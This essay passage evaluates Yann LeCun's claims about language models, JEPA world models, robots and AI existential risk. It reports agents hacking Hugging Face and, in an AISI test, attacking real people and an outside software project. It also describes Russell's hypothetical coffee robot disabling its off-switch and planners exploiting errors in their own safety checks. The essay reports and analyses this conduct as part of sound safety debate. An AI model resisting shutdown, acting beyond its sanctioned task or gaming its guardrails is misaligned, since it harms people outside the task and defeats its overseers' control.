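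METR's newer tests point the same way. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are serious weaknesses of judgement, but both tasks consist entirely of text. LeCun draws the line between language and the physical world, whereas this evidence suggests a line between language tasks that models do well and those that require judgement.

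Paid work is a broader test of planning. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents would need some ability to plan to get near those scores, though even the best still falls short on most projects.

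### Robots

LeCun's argument is stronger for robots and self-driving cars. In a July 2026 post he wrote that robots still lack the competence of a child or a cat. In Seoul he added that no robot can do a task without training for it. He also said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a "Level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

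The teenager has had more than fifteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson, so the comparison with an untrained machine somewhat overstates how quickly people learn. The observation is still correct, because AI has refuted a central conjecture of computer science, but no one has yet built a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house and tidy it as a ten-year-old could.

Many robotics researchers have found language models useful. Four prominent robot controllers from 2024 and 2025 (Physical Intelligence's π0, Figure's Helix, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T N1) start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, and add training on robot data so that it can produce movements. Their designers evidently think that knowledge from text and pictures carries over to physical work. But they also had to add the robot data, which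 supports LeCun's view that language is not enough.

The robot results so far do not favour his alternative either. V-JEPA 2 beat Octo at handling a cup, but Octo is not one of these newer systems, and neither V-JEPA 2 nor LeWorldModel comes close to matching a cat. Robots' clumsiness is good evidence that current AI is missing something, but much weaker evidence that JEPA will provide it.

### The text JEPA study

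On 29 October 2026 LeCun released a more direct comparison between JEPA and LLMs in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). Balestriero and LeCun, who both list AMI Labs as an affiliation, trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters on text and reported that it matched vision models better than LLMs with up to 72 billion parameters did. One influencer declared on X that LeCun had been right (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, 2026).

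The training text described 940 million web images. Each image had its original web description and two captions from an image-captioning program. Balestriero and LeCun trained an encoder to give all the texts about one image similar representations, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. The encoder was not given the images. The idea is that two descriptions of the same scene differ in wording, so the encoder learns to represent the scene they share. Next-token prediction instead links the start of a document to its continuation, which share the author's style as well as the subject.

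"Alignment" here means how closely a text model and a vision model match in which items they represent as similar. The test uses 1,024 captioned images. For each caption, the researchers found the ten most similar captions according to the text model, and the ten images most similar to its picture according to DINOv2, a vision model. The score is the average percentage of those ten captions that belonged to one of the ten images. Chance would give about 1 percent. The text JEPA scored 18.4 percent, and Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the LLMs, scored 15.4 percent.

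Those LLMs date from 2024, and they did not train on the special captions. The program that wrote the captions had learned from images, so some visual knowledge reached the JEPA through the text. In a smaller experiment, replacing the captions with a text-only paraphrase cut the score from 10.7 to 6 percent. Balestriero and LeCun also trained a next-token model of the same size on the same texts, which is a fairer comparison. It scored 11.1 percent. They tuned the settings only for the JEPA, but the difference between the two models is large enough to suggest that the training objective matters.

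Better alignment does not show better reasoning, since the main experiments covered matching, captioning and classification and did not test reasoning or planning. The encoder produces only representations and cannot write a sentence or follow an instruction. To produce captions, the researchers had to attach a separate text generator, which in the best version was a fine-tuned language model. An encoder that discards wording may be better at matching captions to photographs, but the meaning of a proof or a contract can depend on a single "unless". The study supports a narrower criticism of LLMs, that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn which scenes resemble each other.

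### What counts as an LLM, and the forecasts still open

Much of the disagreement depends on what "LLM" means. If it means a network that has only learned to predict text and answers in one pass, LeCun's claim looks sound, and the achievements of 2026 do little to contradict it. The systems behind those achievements start with next-token prediction, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning and let them use tools. If these systems still count as LLMs, as most people use the term, LeCun badly underestimated them.

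Large language models have even moved towards the planning loop in LeCun's own design. A coding agent proposes a change, runs the program and revises it. Because the agent can see the actual results, it needs a learned world model less to predict them. This works because a failed test run costs almost nothing. LeCun's case for world models is strongest in places like a steelworks, where a failed experiment could be very expensive.

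Researchers are also combining the two methods. LLM-JEPA, which LeCun co-wrote, adds a JEPA objective to a language model's next-token prediction, and *ER-JEPA* (2026) extends it by replaying earlier training examples.

Two of LeCun's forecasts have deadlines that have not yet passed. In March 2025 he told the *Big Technology* podcast that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI within two years. That deadline is three months away, and people may dispute the result because they disagree on what "human-level" requires. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. The leading companies still build on them, so the industry would have to change sharply by January 2030 for him to be right.

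## Why does LeCun reject the argument that AI could end humanity?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. The usual argument that this could happen starts with people giving a very capable system a goal that leaves out something they care about. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so even a system without malice has reason to seek all of these at people's expense. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

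LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks dangerous systems are far off, machines will have no urge to dominate, and engineers will make AI safe much as they made aircraft safe. The engineering claim matters most because the other two get weaker if his company succeeds in building machines that plan towards goals.

### Are dangerous systems far away?

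In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

The clumsiness of today's robots is less reassuring than it looks. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that AI would only need to match the best human AI researchers to become dangerous, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and use them to build better systems, including better robots. He also points out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a system with no body could do harm by paying or persuading people to act for it.

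In a 2019 online debate, LeCun compared worrying about such machines to arguing about the sex of angels, because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for one. He published a design three years later, and AMI Labs exists to build it. He can still argue that the design will take many years to mature, but it gives both sides something concrete to discuss.

Bengio used to share LeCun's view of when superhuman AI would arrive. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, and in 2023 he cut his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He accepts that an important breakthrough may still be missing. But laws and treaties can take decades, so a government that waits until the date is certain will probably start too late.

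### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the best-known version of this argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one. AI never went through natural selection, so in their view it can be intelligent without wanting to survive or rule. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance.

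Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in the online debate that followed. Imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some probability q that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect

1 − q if it leaves the button alone, and 1 if it presses it.

However small q is, pressing the button is better. Nobody gave this robot an instinct for survival or power.

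LeCun replied that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. He compared the worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people. In Russell's example, adding a penalty larger than q for pressing the button is enough to make the robot leave the person alone. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would always win if it had similar computing power.

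LeCun's reply gives up much of his original argument. If safety depends on adding the right penalties, the absence of an instinct to dominate isn't enough, and people have to foresee what needs a penalty. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once the side effects became clear, and he took this as evidence that people correct bad objectives. Russell saw the episode as proof that a sophisticated company had put the wrong objective into a system reaching billions of people. Facebook could change its software because the software did not resist, but a system that plans ahead might resist, since a new objective would stop it from achieving the old one.

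Orangutans show that a mind can be intelligent without being ambitious, but engineers could still build an ambitious one. A machine that searches for the most efficient plan to reach a goal has more in common with Russell's robot than with an orangutan.

### Jet engines and second chances

In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He had made the same comparison in 2019, when he said that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. Engineers learned from the failures, which is how most technology became safe. LeCun also expects AI progress to come gradually and in different fields, so no all-powerful AI will appear overnight.

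In his FAQ, Bengio responds to a version of this argument, which says that nobody could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He answers that AI was already well past that stage, since 100 million people were using ChatGPT. Governments can also require licences, audits and tests of dangerous abilities without knowing exactly what future systems will look like. The aviation comparison arguably supports Bengio more than LeCun, because regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers.

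Engineers can learn from a plane crash because almost all of humanity survives it. Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts against a system cleverer than they are. He compares safety instructions to laws, which governments keep patching as companies find loopholes. An AI that can't easily reach its goal while respecting every reading of its instructions has reason to search for a reading that permits what its makers meant to forbid.

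Much of this disagreement is about speed. Bengio accepts that society could adapt if AI improved slowly enough. He worries most that a single better algorithm, combined with the computers and data companies already have, could produce a sudden jump. LeCun's confidence depends on that not happening, and the main reason he has given is that past progress was gradual.

### Is AMI Labs' design safe by construction?

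LeCun wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and not by fine-tuning as LLMs are, according to the talk that Language Log transcribed. He calls this objective-driven AI. Slides from a talk he gave at MIT, LeCun (2023), describe the aim as learning to plan complex actions that satisfy objectives. AMI Labs likewise promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". A guardrail is an extra objective that penalises any plan the world model predicts will break a safety condition. In its simplest form, the rule is to choose the plan with the lowest value of

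task cost + predicted guardrail cost.

This has a real advantage. Fine-tuning gives an LLM a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and an unusual request may get round it. In LeCun's design every plan faces the same check before the machine acts, and engineers can alter the check without retraining the whole system. (In Seoul he was kinder to fine-tuning, and cited it as a reason not to fear LLMs.)

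But the check uses predicted harm, and the prediction may be wrong. Suppose plan A costs 1 and might cause harm, which costs 10. Plan B costs 3 and is harmless. If the world model puts A's chance of harm at 1 percent, A scores

1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1,

and the system chooses it. If the true chance is 50 percent, A's real expected cost is

1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6,

twice the cost of B. The system has followed its rule perfectly and made the worse choice.

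Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 plans like A, each with a true 50 percent chance of harm, and the model judges 99 percent of them correctly. Those 990 plans score 6, so B scores better. The other ten wrongly score 1.1, and a planner that searches all 1,000 will choose one of those ten every time. A heavier penalty would help, but not with a plan whose danger the model misses entirely. A very heavy penalty could also stop the machine from doing anything useful.

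Current world models are far too unreliable for this job, because changing a background colour can ruin their planning. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model meant for safety-critical use. This is a problem for AMI Labs, whose intended markets include health care and industrial control.

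AMI Labs does not appear to have published a safety policy or any safety research. This is less alarming in a young company with no product than in one with millions of users, but "controllable and safe" for now describes what the company hopes to build.

### Byrnes's critique

Even if a machine could predict perfectly, its designers would still have to decide what to penalise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that LeCun's 2022 paper leaves this problem unsolved. The machine proposed in the paper has an "intrinsic cost" module, a fixed component that scores how uncomfortable a situation is, much as pain and hunger do in animals. LeCun suggested that the module might include hunger, pain, curiosity and social drives such as enjoying human company and disliking human suffering.

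Byrnes first objects that the selfish drives lead back to instrumental convergence. If a robot dislikes having a low battery and realizes that people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger wouldn't be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives, and the system may need curiosity to learn.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone knows how to write the social drives. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess at a method. In his version, people label videos by whether the humans in them seem happy, a network learns to predict the labels, and engineers put that network in the machine and train it no further. The machine could then score well by keeping people drugged and grateful. It might even find that videos with certain strange textures make the network predict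 extreme happiness. A planner searches for high scores, so it will tend to find such errors, just as the planner above found the ten misjudged plans.

One reader objected that LeCun's module would probably receive the world model's representations rather than raw video. That might help, but the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its representations can shift while the module that reads them stays fixed.

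*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) offers a fuller answer. It proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, the version of LeCun's design that plans at several levels of detail. The controller would track how far social and selfish motives are driving each plan, and make the system reconsider the plan when the balance looks unusual. Other components would check plans against ethics, science and other disciplines. The post concedes that the controller could fail, or that the robot could tamper with it, but adds that rival approaches can't be proven safe either. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code would implement the extra checks, even if only one person's opinion of a good plan counted.

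Byrnes's critique is strong, but it doesn't show that LeCun's approach must fail. Separating the world model from the objective gives researchers two identifiable parts to work on. LeCun has described where human values would go in the system, but he has not yet explained what should go there.

### Rogue agents and the *Fortune* interview

By the autumn of 2026, critics could cite a real case instead of the hypothetical coffee robot. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. The headline applies the phrase to human extinction, but in the article it refers to the rogue agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed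 to keep a program away from outside systems.

A different incident partly supports LeCun. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found in July that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Human choices about the test made the incident possible, and stricter containment would probably have prevented it.

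However, the agents had not been doing exactly what they were asked. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked an outside software project. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had improved.

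LeCun could reply that the agents were still pursuing their assigned task and had only chosen bad means. But a system pursuing an assigned goal by methods nobody wanted is the pattern he dismissed in 2019. Read this way, the incident is a small example of that pattern, though it falls far short of showing that AI could end humanity.

LeCun says LLMs don't reliably predict the consequences of their actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). But predicting harm doesn't by itself make a system avoid it. LeCun's design might do better, because a guardrail would make the system account for predicted harm when choosing a plan. Someone would still have to design the system to penalize that kind of harm.

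The rest of the interview was more personal. LeCun called effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, "super toxic" and a "complete disaster". He said its followers in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "completely deluded" and later "crazy", and pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of a charity close to the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. His family ties and state of mind have no bearing on whether the argument about badly specified goals is correct.

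### Regulation and open models

LeCun has also accused those who warn of catastrophe of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for espionage, he told US senator Chris Murphy that people seeking such rules were manipulating the senator. He said they wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

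Large AI companies might well benefit from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. But LeCun also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both charges can be true only if the companies think favourable rules are worth the bad publicity. Regulatory capture also doesn't explain the warnings from Bengio, a university professor, or Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Bengio, in turn, says that people who oppose regulation often have a financial interest in racing ahead, and LeCun now has such an interest.

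The safety arguments conflict most over open models. LeCun fears that a few companies will control everyone's AI. Some defenders of openness add that if everybody has powerful AI, good systems will outnumber bad ones, which resembles his idea of building machines to stop rogue machines. Bengio replies that having more good systems may not help where attack is easier than defence. For instance, someone could prepare a biological attack in secret, and defenders would only start looking for a cure once it had begun.

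A company also can't recall or repair an open model after people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In October 2026, AISI tested a possible remedy by filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open protein models. The filtering worked and was selective, but its effects might not survive further training. Tapestry, the shared model LeCun promoted again in Seoul, would spread control over training among many countries, but it would have the same problem after release.

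In 2024 Bengio thought that open models were plausibly doing more good than harm, because they let academics study safety. He also shares LeCun's concern about concentrated power. He would restrict only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and would leave that decision to democratic governments rather than company executives.

### Hinton and Bengio

LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio know the technology as well as he does, so ignorance can't explain the disagreement. Hinton stresses that copies of a neural network can share what they have learned by exchanging trillions of parameters, while people pass on a few bits a second through speech. Bengio was something of a mediator in the 2019 debate, suggesting that LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem of machines' values and Russell would not. He has since moved a long way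 towards Russell's position, as CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) shows.

In his FAQ, Bengio invites sceptics to put numbers on their doubts. He estimates the risk of catastrophe as

A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D).

A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI. If so, B is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and C is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences then prevent disaster. The formula treats B and C as independent, which is a simplification. A fairly sceptical person might choose 20 percent for A, 10 percent each for B and C, and 90 percent for D. The result is

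0.2 × 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.0038,

or about one chance in 260. Few people would board an aircraft with those odds.

LeCun would presumably choose lower values for A and C and a higher value for D, based on his arguments about timing, instincts and engineering. Those arguments have little bearing on B. In 2019 he and Zador wrote that people would almost certainly turn AI into a weapon, and that at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. They offered the reassurance that humans would still command the robots.
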